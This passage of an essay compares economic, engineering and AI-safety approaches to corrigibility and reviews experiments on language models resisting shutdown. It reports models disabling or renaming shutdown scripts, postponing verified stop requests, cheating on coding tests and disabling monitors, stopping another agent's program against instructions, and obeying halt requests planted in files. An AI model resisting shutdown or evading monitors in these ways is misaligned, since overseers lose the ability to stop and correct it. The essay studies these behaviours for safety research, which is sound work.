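Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied these ideas to AI. A complete contract would specify the agent's payment for every action in every circumstance, just as a reward function assigns a value to every action in every state. Neither can be fully specified in practice, for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, covering more cases takes more work, and some aims can't be expressed in terms that a court can verify or an algorithm can learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around collecting points without finishing the race.

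They raise the important objection that employees have their own aims, while an AI gets its aims from its designer, so the AI and the designer should have no conflict. They reply that the AI pursues the reward it was given, which differs from what the designer wants, so the interests of the AI and the designer conflict once the AI is running.

Some economic remedies have counterparts in AI. An employer can align a worker's interests with her own by selling him the business, so that he keeps the profits. The counterpart is to give an AI the true human objective, which designers cannot write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, such as making a photo-tagging system's reward depend partly on bad publicity for the company.

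They also suggest that designers may have to "buy out" an AI that would lose from a change to its reward, as employers pay workers to give up an old contract. The terms of the old contract then determine the compensation. In the button example, the smallest compensation that makes the agent accept a stop is 7.5 for a task worth 10, and 97.5 for a task worth 100. Designers who expect to correct an agent later therefore have a reason to keep its first rewards small.

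Another suggestion comes from research on signalling, which studies how people reveal private information through choices that others would find harder to imitate. A badly aligned AI loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, so an AI's willingness to ask for intervention might reveal how well aligned it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the AI could get around this by asking only about actions on which it already agrees with people.

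Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on the institutions around contracts. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, knowing that a court, an employer or their own conscience would treat avoiding the vase as part of the agreement. A worker told to stop would also understand that hiring someone else to finish the job would defy the order. An AI that could consult norms in this way might avoid actions that defeat a constraint even when the constraint doesn't list them, but they present this as a research agenda, not a method.

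### Contracts with whom?

Much of the later work on contracts and AI concerns people and companies. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is the company that provides a model, and its hidden action is which model it runs. If the customer can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the hidden-action problem disappears. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to online accounts. The user has the formal right to use the account, but the platform may decide in practice whether an AI agent can use it on their behalf.

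Other researchers treat the AI system itself as the agent. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument about incomplete contracts to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and the reward model, which scores its outputs, as the contract.

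*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes dividing residual control rights between agents and people. Agents would keep routine decisions and those that leave no time to ask, such as swerving to avoid a collision, while people would keep strategic, novel and irreversible ones. It acknowledges that many low-risk decisions by an agent may add up to a larger risk.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. These agents know things the supervisor does not, because each works from its own context (the text available to it) and may not reveal its reasoning. Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, is a form of the agency problem, and that economists have already defined such behaviour and worked out remedies.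 The comparison fits the problem well. The remedies they describe include better monitoring, tests that distinguish superficial from robust alignment, and payments, which work only if the model values them.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) addresses this condition. It holds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, and proposes measuring the response instead of assuming it. For personal assistants that work for the same user for weeks, it treats memory, reputation and the continuation of the agent's identity as things a contract can offer or withhold.

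Lenders have long used a similar threat. In a model by Hart and Moore, a manager can pocket the company's income, but the lender can seize the company if she misses a payment. If she expects to make 100 next year by staying in charge, she has a reason to pay 80 now. She may still be able to bargain the payment down towards what the lender would get by selling the assets. The threat doesn't work in the company's last year, because she has no future income to lose.

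An AI that values its own continuation would respond to the same threat but have more reason to avoid shutdown. In the button example, if staying on added 5 to the value of finishing, blocking would gain 5 instead of 3. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* also makes the agent's patience depend on whether its identity continues, and Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that more patient agents will give up more to keep running.

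### Wages, exit and courts

Contract theory was developed for people, and much of what makes contracts work has no reliable equivalent for an AI agent.

| | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Largely given, and roughly known | Shaped by training, and uncertain |
| Payment | Wages | Rewards during training, and later only what the agent has come to value |
| Exit | Can decline the job or leave | Usually cannot, though the developer can replace it |
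| Enforcement | Courts and reputation | Technical controls, if the agent cannot alter them |

AI designers have an advantage in the first row. Aghion and Tirole mention that employers can bring subordinates' interests closer to their own through recruitment and training, but they treat the degree of agreement as fixed. An AI developer can try to change it directly, for instance by training an agent to value a stopped task as much as a finished one. This would solve the button example without any payment.

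The difficulty is finding out whether the training worked. Suppose the designer believes that the agent values finishing at 10 and sets the payment for a stop at 8, but the trained agent actually values finishing at 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.2 and blocking it is worth 19, so the agent blocks it. If the agent valued finishing at only 5, it would press the button itself, because pressing would be worth 7 and leaving it alone 6.2.

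Economists have methods for dealing with agents whose characteristics they don't know, but these generally start from a list of possibilities. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, studies an agent whose model of the world differs from the principal's. The principal has a finite set of candidate models and uses the agent's behaviour to infer which one fits. Nobody has such a list for the aims that training might produce. An employer can also learn that the terms are too poor when an employee rejects them, whereas an AI agent that dislikes its compensation for being stopped may reveal this only by blocking the stop button.

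## Which parts of corrigibility have no counterpart in control engineering or human factors?

An employer can compensate a worker for losing his job, but she has to guess how much he wants to keep it. The designer of an AI agent can instead try to shape the agent's preferences so that it doesn't care whether people stop it. Several proposals for corrigible agents do this, and they are the most likely to contain something that engineers had not already studied.

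### Paying the agent exactly enough

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and he, Soares and others analysed it in the 2015 paper on corrigibility. The designer adds a correction to the agent's reward that applies only if someone presses the button, and sets it so that being stopped is worth as much as carrying on. In the button example the correction is 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

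As with a contract payment for being stopped, too large a correction makes the agent press the button itself, and the right amount depends on the value of the task. The correction therefore has to be a formula:

correction = E[reward if nobody presses] − E[reward if somebody presses]

With this correction, the agent's expected total is the reward it expects if nobody presses the button, however likely a press is. This removes the motive to block the button, but it also causes the method's main weakness, which is that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and so, like a safely interruptible agent, has no reason to prepare for a stop. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) summarise the objections that Soares and colleagues raised in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

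Suppose the agent runs a furnace, and a sudden stop will ruin the furnace unless a cooling pump is ready. Ruining the furnace is a loss of 50, and keeping the pump ready is a loss of 1. Without the pump, the correction rises to 60 to make up for the ruined furnace, so the agent still expects 10. With the pump it expects 9, so it doesn't keep the pump ready.

The formula can also reward an agent for choosing when people stop it. Suppose half of its jobs are worth 10 and half are worth 2. If it can get someone to press the button whenever a job is poor, the jobs that nobody stops are all worth 10, and the correction raises the stopped ones to 10 as well, so the average rises from 6 to 10. Basing the correction on the value of the current job would remove this incentive.

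Utility indifference resembles bumpless transfer, in which a controller adjusts an internal sum so that its output doesn't jump when a person hands back control. Both methods change a number inside the machine to offset the effect of an override. But unlike the agent, the controller has no way to influence whether it is overridden.

### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's theorems do not rule out agents that have no preference about the button, and he proposes a way to build one. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

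Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would not resist shutdown half the time. Agents in the real world, they say, choose between gambles over how long they will run, and an agent of this kind should be neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

In the version of the button example where blocking reduces the reward by 1 and only lowers the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.2, an agent that maximises expected reward blocks, because its expected reward is 7 if it blocks and 6 if it doesn't. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each possible length of the run. Blocking gives it −1 instead of 0 if it is stopped early, and 9 instead of 10 if it finishes, so it leaves the button alone.

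The step from random choice to neutrality needs further assumptions. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates these assumptions to a person who chooses to settle a decision by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, but describe their fuller argument as "somewhat speculative". Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that comparing runs of equal length gives a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as much weight as certain survival.

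### Training for indifference to length

Thornley and colleagues train for this with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small world many times in a row, and for each coin it collects in round *i* it earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

*c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, *N* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and *k* is the number of possible lengths. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long run in both of its first two rounds, the multiplier in the third round is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with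 equal probability and collect as much as possible within it.

In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality by how randomly the agent chose between the two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each equally often. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

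*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to neural networks and tested the agents in environments not used in training.

| Agents | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same world | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agents, same world | New | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks (PPO), new worlds | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
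| Neural networks (PPO), new worlds | New | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Neural networks (A2C), new worlds | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks (A2C), new worlds | New | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The new reward also worked when the designers didn't know the value of *m*. In a world where one coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5 without the division. A score of 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent can reach it while choosing one length 89 per cent of the time.

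The results for language models are weaker. The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced earlier figures that partly reflected the order of the options. Four models trained to choose shutdown times at random then took a different test, in which they could give up some of their score to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one case, a model could cut the chance of an early shutdown from 65 to 25 per cent. Doing so would lower its score from 3 to 1 if it stopped early and from 9 to 7 if it stopped late, but raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

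A neutral agent would always decline, but the trained models paid in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers. They paid 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward. When there was less to gain from paying, the difference was 17 to 27 points, and two of the four models paid less than half the time. Added randomness alone would have moved the rates towards half, but not below it. The training therefore pushed the models in the intended direction, but none was close to neutral.

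### The work such agents give up

Thorstad objects to the measure of usefulness. It scores an agent only on how well it did for the length of run it chose, so an agent that chooses a short run and collects its one coin gets the top score, even if a longer run would have brought in far more. If the best coin in the long run were worth 100 instead of 3, an agent that chose at random would average 51, while one that always pressed the button would get 100, and the gap has no upper limit. Thorstad compares such an agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores the effect of not paying on his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

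Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues elsewhere that neutral agents can still be useful, since they can prefer to finish a task sooner and do it well. But nobody has tested this by training agents to be neutral and measuring how much they get done overall.

Thorstad's objection matters most for jobs in which staying on is part of the work. A neutral cleaning robot that might run for one hour or three has no reason to detour to its charger just to improve its chance of running for three. Its owners could charge it themselves, but it would be harder for them to maintain an agent that spent months on a research project and had to keep renewing its own computing budget. The loss may be worth accepting if the alternative is an agent that resists shutdown, but Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this to be the alternative.

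### Letting the agent refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and turns it into one that accepts correction. It treats shutdown as one kind of change to the agent's goal. It has three parts:

1. The agent gains the power to refuse any correction, at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. The agent's new reward for each action is the value that its original goal would expect from that action if the agent refused all corrections. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses, whether or not it refuses, and cares about no later reward.
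3. The agent earns a small bonus for accepting corrections.

In the button example, with a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, accept a stop | 6 | 10.1 |
| Leave the button, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Block the button, accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |
| Block the button, refuse a stop | 9 | 9 |

The agent leaves the button alone and stops when asked. It gains nothing by pressing the button itself, because the bonus is for being willing to accept a correction rather than for receiving one. Hudson proves that, under his assumptions, the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until someone asks for a change.

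One assumption is that the original goal doesn't value its own survival as an end in itself. Another is that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivates it. This could fail if people treated a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects such a difference to favour the corrigible agent. Interfering with the correction channel must also have at least a small downside for the agent, which would otherwise have no firm reason to avoid it.

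The hardest assumption for an engineer to accept is that the agent can refuse a shutdown request and keep running. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to override every other function, while Hudson's design lets the agent refuse and relies on it never wanting to. Suppose cautious operators also fit a relay that cuts the power, and the agent expects them to use it 40 per cent of the time however it responds to requests. Leaving the relay alone is now worth about 6 to the agent and disabling it about 9, so the agent disables it. The guarantee covers only shutdown channels that the designers have designated. In one of Hudson's gridworlds, the agent is meant to accept a designated shutdown signal and disable an undesignated one. Designers who want an independent backup would have to designate it too, and let the agent refuse it without penalty.

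Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. They had to write code for tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time without the transformed goal and 1 per cent of the time with it. The models with the transformed goal still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, since the method makes an agent correctable but does not make it honest. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but Hudson leaves the more relevant test, training a language model on the goal directly, to future work.

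### Correction that outlives the agent

Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to survive when an agent modifies itself or builds other agents. A shutdown button is of little use if the agent has already handed its work to a program without one.

None of the three proposals, in its basic form, guarantees that the agents an AI builds can also be shut down. An agent with utility indifference expects that its button will not be pressed, so it will build a successor without a button if that saves one unit of utility. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that preferences between runs of equal length give no guarantee about subagents either. However, it argues that copying itself is the easiest way for such an agent to build another, and that an exact copy would share its preferences. It adds that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was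 building, so people would probably notice.

Hudson's basic method rewards an action by its expected value under the original goal, and successors that nobody can correct would score higher under that goal. He therefore extends the power of free refusal to corrections of every agent that the first one creates. He also subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible difference in value between actions, for creating an agent that doesn't pass corrigibility on. This works like the gaps between the weights in Nayebi's ranked objectives, and it has the same familiar difficulty that somebody must list the forbidden actions. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, a ban on training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could approximate the list.

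He deals with self-modification by giving the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so an action that rewrites the reward takes effect too late to raise it.

Control engineers have long built adaptive controllers, which change their own gains as they learn about the plant. The designer fixes both the target and the rule for changing the gains, so the controller makes no choice about whether its next version should obey the operator.

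Computer security has a closer precedent for a property that persists through a line of successors. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into a running program, that recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself and inserts a hidden back door. The back door survives in every later version, although it appears nowhere in the source code. But Thompson's compiler followed fixed instructions and had no goal that dropping the back door would serve, whereas corrigibility has to persist in an agent that might do better at its task without it.

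### A supervisor that forbids events

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed a theory of machines that move from state to state through distinct events, such as "start", "finish" and "break down". They called it supervisory control, but their supervisor is a computed policy, not a person. The supervisor can forbid some events, called controllable, but not others. It can enforce a rule exactly when no uncontrollable event can break it. If one can, their method finds the least restrictive enforceable version of the rule.

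Suppose a designer wants an agent never to run a copy of itself on an outside server. If the supervisor can't stop the agent from copying itself once it has network access, the supervisor has to forbid granting that access. The shields that protect learning agents use much the same reasoning, and the guarantee holds even if the machine chooses the worst possible sequence of events.

The theory can therefore handle a plant that would disconnect its supervisor, provided the disconnection, or an event that must come before it, is controllable. The theory needs a complete list of events, and it doesn't change what the plant would do if the supervisor made a mistake. In later extensions, where the supervisor can only partly observe the plant, the supervisor must respond in the same way to sequences of events that look the same to it. If it can't tell an honest progress report from a false one,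 it has to allow both or forbid both.

### Opponents and intruders

Control theory can describe a plant with aims of its own. In the 1950s, Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed pursuit and evasion, as when a missile chases an aircraft. The evader chooses its moves to defeat the pursuer, and each side plans for the other's best response. An agent that anticipates and avoids its overseers is an evader in this sense.

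Isaacs took the evader's aim as given, because a missile designer cannot choose what the enemy pilot wants. The designer of an AI agent has some influence over its aims, and utility indifference and the other two proposals are attempts to use that influence.

Attacks on industrial control systems come even closer. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, altered the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings that it had recorded earlier. In 2017 the Triton malware attacked the safety controllers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Engineers discovered it after an error by the attackers caused some of the controllers to trip.

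In 2009, the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed that a controller detect replayed sensor recordings by adding a small random signal to its commands and checking that the measurements respond to it. A recording would not contain the response, though the extra signal makes control slightly worse. Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi later proved that no method can reliably reconstruct a system's state if an attacker controls more than half of its sensors. The same limit applies to an overseer who learns what an agent is doing mainly from the agent's own reports.

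After an intrusion, engineers can shut the attacker out, remove the malware and restore the original program. With an agent that resists correction, the original program is the problem, and it has legitimate access because it needs that access to do its job.

### Captains who accept correction

Human factors researchers have tried to make people more willing to accept correction. After several airline crashes in the 1970s in which the captain didn't act on crew members' doubts, airlines began to teach what became known as crew resource management. The training teaches co-pilots to challenge the captain and captains to listen.

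This is the nearest thing in the field to training for corrigibility, and it aims at a disposition rather than a mechanism. But the captain already wants to land safely and will die in the crash if the co-pilot's warning is right and is ignored. The training has to overcome pride and habit, but it doesn't have to work on a captain who would gain by flying on.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described part of the problem in a 1960 *Science* article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He warned that machines might act too fast for people to interfere. A driver who sees the wall too late can't stop the car, however good the brakes are. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

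That part of the warning concerns slow overseers, whom human factors researchers later studied in detail. Wiener came closer to corrigibility when he compared machines to slaves. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. Soares and colleagues faced the same tension but tried to design a reward that would resolve it. Wiener proposed no such design, and his article doesn't describe a machine that concludes it should keep itself running.

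Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in *Science* that a machine's apparent intentions are only those of its programmer. Even if that is true, a machine can still resist being shut down. In the button example, the programmer intended only that the agent finish the task, and the agent blocks the button because the arithmetic of that goal favors doing so.

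### Why build such an agent at all?

An engineer might say that the precedents lack a theory of machines that resist correction because engineers sensibly avoid building them. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz expressed the principle in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak". To prevent leaks, designers should first reduce the amount of dangerous chemical on site, then add alarms and valves. The equivalent for AI would be to build systems with narrow tasks, few permissions and no way to modify themselves or reach their own off-switch. On this view, a designer who needs utility indifference has already made the mistake of building a machine that might resist correction.

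The argument is strong where a narrow system is enough, and many business tasks don't need an agent that can rewrite its own code. But engineers sometimes accept a hazard when they can't get the benefit without it. For example, some fighter aircraft are designed to be unstable because this makes them more agile, and they would go out of control within seconds if their computers stopped correcting them.

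AI developers can't yet make the same choice responsibly. Engineers can measure how unstable the aircraft is and test the controller across the whole range of speeds and angles at which it will fly, but AI developers can't yet measure how strongly an agent prefers to keep running, or list the conditions in which that preference might matter. Until they can, following Kletz's advice is safer for any single developer, but it doesn't protect that developer from a competitor who ignores it.

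## Do today's AI systems resist shutdown, and which field explains it?

Since 2025, several groups have asked language models to stop in the middle of a job and counted how often they complied, but nobody can yet measure an AI agent's preference for running.

### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research published the best-known of these experiments in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen leading models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a small program to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message that the next fetch would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted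 in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

Those runs did not include an instruction to allow shutdown. When the researchers added one to the user's message, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the current task lowered its rate to 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

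*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on law and the interruption of AI agents, reports that the experiment included more than 100,000 trials and that some models resisted shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions, which a model should normally give more weight than a user's messages.

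Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind post, they rebuilt the quiz so that a model had to collect all the questions before submitting any answers, and a shutdown partway through would lose all its work. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

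| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only that the next fetch would shut it down | 7% |
| Also, beforehand, that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| That shutdown outranked everything else, and that it should keep fetching | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, but the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

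The researchers counted any action other than an immediate fetch as a failure, including an attempt by the model to save its results or submit early, so the 7 per cent does not mean that the model sabotaged the script in the other 93 per cent of runs. But in the second version, some of the failures were attempts to rename the script or remove its permission to run. The clearest instructions also ended the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

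Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the quiz gives little evidence of a wish to survive and points to accidents caused by unclear instructions. A commenter on the post objected that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, and obey only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. Clearer wording would then outweigh the motive without removing it. One of the researchers replied that instruction following and a task-specific reason were enough to explain the results, and that a general tendency towards self-preservation remained possible but unsupported.

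These readings are hard to separate. A clear instruction may work like the dislike of blocking in the button example, which kept the agent from blocking on a task worth 10 but not on one worth 100. The version with the late shutdown doesn't separate them, because an agent that has already finished has nothing to gain by blocking. Google DeepMind's team raised the stakes for the model itself by threatening to wipe it, but didn't raise the value of the unfinished task.

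A much newer model has shown the same pattern. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, reported tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the tests as using the same kind of maths quiz. The model disabled the shutdown script in 39 per cent of runs after a bare warning, and in 2.56 per cent when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. The second figure matches one run in 39, so the sample may have been small. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun's researchers blamed the model's "drive to finish the job". In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to.

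### Stop requests that an agent can check

A model in the maths quiz has to guess what its user would want, and it has no means of finding out who sent the warning. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave the agent a way to check. Thornley is one of the authors. Their method turns any recording of an agent at work into a test:

1. They take a recorded session. The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and a coding assistant).
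2. They cut the recording at some point and insert a stop request there. The operator's software signs the request with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The model under test reads the history up to that point and replies. It can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the signature. Software outside the model does the checking, so the model doesn't have to judge the signature itself.

The request comes in six wordings. One is a plain "Stop now, please", another says that a human overseer wants an emergency halt, and a third warns that the agent has used 95 per cent of its budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Combining seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings and ten cutting points gives 63,000 tests.

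On average, the models failed to comply, by postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task, in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models and benchmarks. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench but only 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were about 0.3 per cent or lower on all three benchmarks.

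These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor did further work, such as empty or garbled answers. When they are included, 9.7 per cent of the requests on Terminal-Bench did not produce a stop. A function that failed that often would barely reach the lowest of the four reliability levels in IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic shutdown systems.

Biyani and colleagues also tested the requests on the two benchmarks as plain text, unsigned and without naming anyone as the trusted operator. Non-compliance rose for every model on at least one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5.

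The comparison exaggerates the effect, because a reply with no decision counts as non-compliance only in the runs without signatures. If every reply that fails to register a stop counts as non-compliance in both conditions, the average on Terminal-Bench is 9.7 per cent with the check and 17.3 per cent without it. On SWE-bench, the averages are 3.2 and 6.6 per cent. Verification therefore roughly halves the failures. It seems to have done harm for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench, where 28.5 per cent of requests produced no stop with the check, compared with 6.7 per cent without it.

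The version with signatures changed more than the check. The agents were also told that a trusted operator existed, and each request included a reminder that the message was an operator's directive. These additions could settle doubt about what the message was as well as who had sent it.

### Ignored stops and false stops

A stranger can easily stop an agent that obeys every stop request. To measure this, Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt request inside data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as a spreadsheet or a piece of code. They planted 32 of these requests for each model and gave the models no way to verify them. The right response was to continue the task.

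| Model | Did not comply, with check | Did not comply, no check | Did not comply, no check, overseer's halt only | False halts obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
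| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 |

Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol ignored few genuine requests and obeyed many false ones, while Qwen did the reverse. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot check where a request came from "trade one failure for the other".

The trade-off between obeying genuine halts and ignoring planted ones looks less strict when both use the same wording. All the planted requests used the wording of the overseer's halt, and Fable 5 ignored only 4 per cent of genuine requests in that wording. Most of its failures to obey came with other wordings, especially the token-budget warning, which it did not obey in 70 per cent of tests. So even without a signature, Fable 5 could mostly tell a genuine halt in the overseer's wording from one planted in a file. The samples are small, with 50 genuine halts and 32 planted ones per model.

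Engineers face the same choice between missed and spurious trips. If ignoring a genuine stop request does 20 times as much harm as halting for a false one, the agent should obey any request with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being genuine, since 0.05 × 20 is about equal to 0.95 × 1. Gemini's behaviour would suit an operator with those values, but Qwen's would not.

But an attacker who finds that an agent stops for anyone has a reason to send more stop requests, so the rate of false stops depends on how readily the agent obeys. A faulty pressure sensor doesn't raise false alarms more often when the plant responds to them.

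A signature adds information, so it should reduce both kinds of error, as two-out-of-three voting does for sensors. The experiment supports only half of this, because Biyani and colleagues planted no false requests in the runs with the signature check, and every check the software ran confirmed the request.

Engineers would also avoid a stop mechanism that depends on the equipment's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking older models to stop with enforcing the stop. Agents received a halt message partway through a server health check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. Neither model ever mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and when it arrived in the conversation they acknowledged it all 20 times but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs.

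A small program outside the model, which ended the run as soon as the halt marker appeared, stopped all 120 runs across six models and produced no false stops. This is ordinary fail-safe design, but the program needs a signature check as much as a model does. Otherwise, anyone who can write the marker can stop the agent.

### Priorities, doubt or the unfinished task

The researchers offer three explanations for why models carry on, and each has a home in a different field.

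| Explanation | Field | What should end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody said whether stopping outranks the task | Economics, as an incomplete contract | An explicit ranking |
| The agent doubts that the request is genuine | Computer security | A reliable check of the sender |
| Finishing is worth more to the agent than obeying | AI safety, as an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown | Removing the gain from finishing, or outweighing it |

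**Unclear priorities** explain much of the resistance in the maths quiz. The users had asked for answers without saying what to do if a shutdown got in the way, just as the power plant's contract did not mention ash. Once the researchers added an instruction for that case, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always complied. Grok 4 fits this explanation less well, since it resisted in 67 per cent of runs even with an instruction that covered the conflict directly. Unclear priorities also do not explain why most models resisted more when the researchers moved the same instruction to the system prompt.

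**Doubt about the sender** was the most common reason models gave on Terminal-Bench, accounting for 38.6 per cent of non-compliant replies there. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in such cases. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 per cent of its replies after a successful check and in 28.7 per cent of the others. But Qwen chose when to check, and it may have done so mainly when it was already likely to stop. An experimenter could test this by giving the result of the check to a random half of the agents, whether or not they asked for it. If doubt is the cause, that half should almost always comply.

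If **a drive to finish** explains the resistance, it should persist even when the instructions are clearly ranked and the shutdown request is confirmed as genuine, and some of it does. Among the non-compliant replies, 60.8 per cent on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench came after the agent had learned that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but "unsubmitted".

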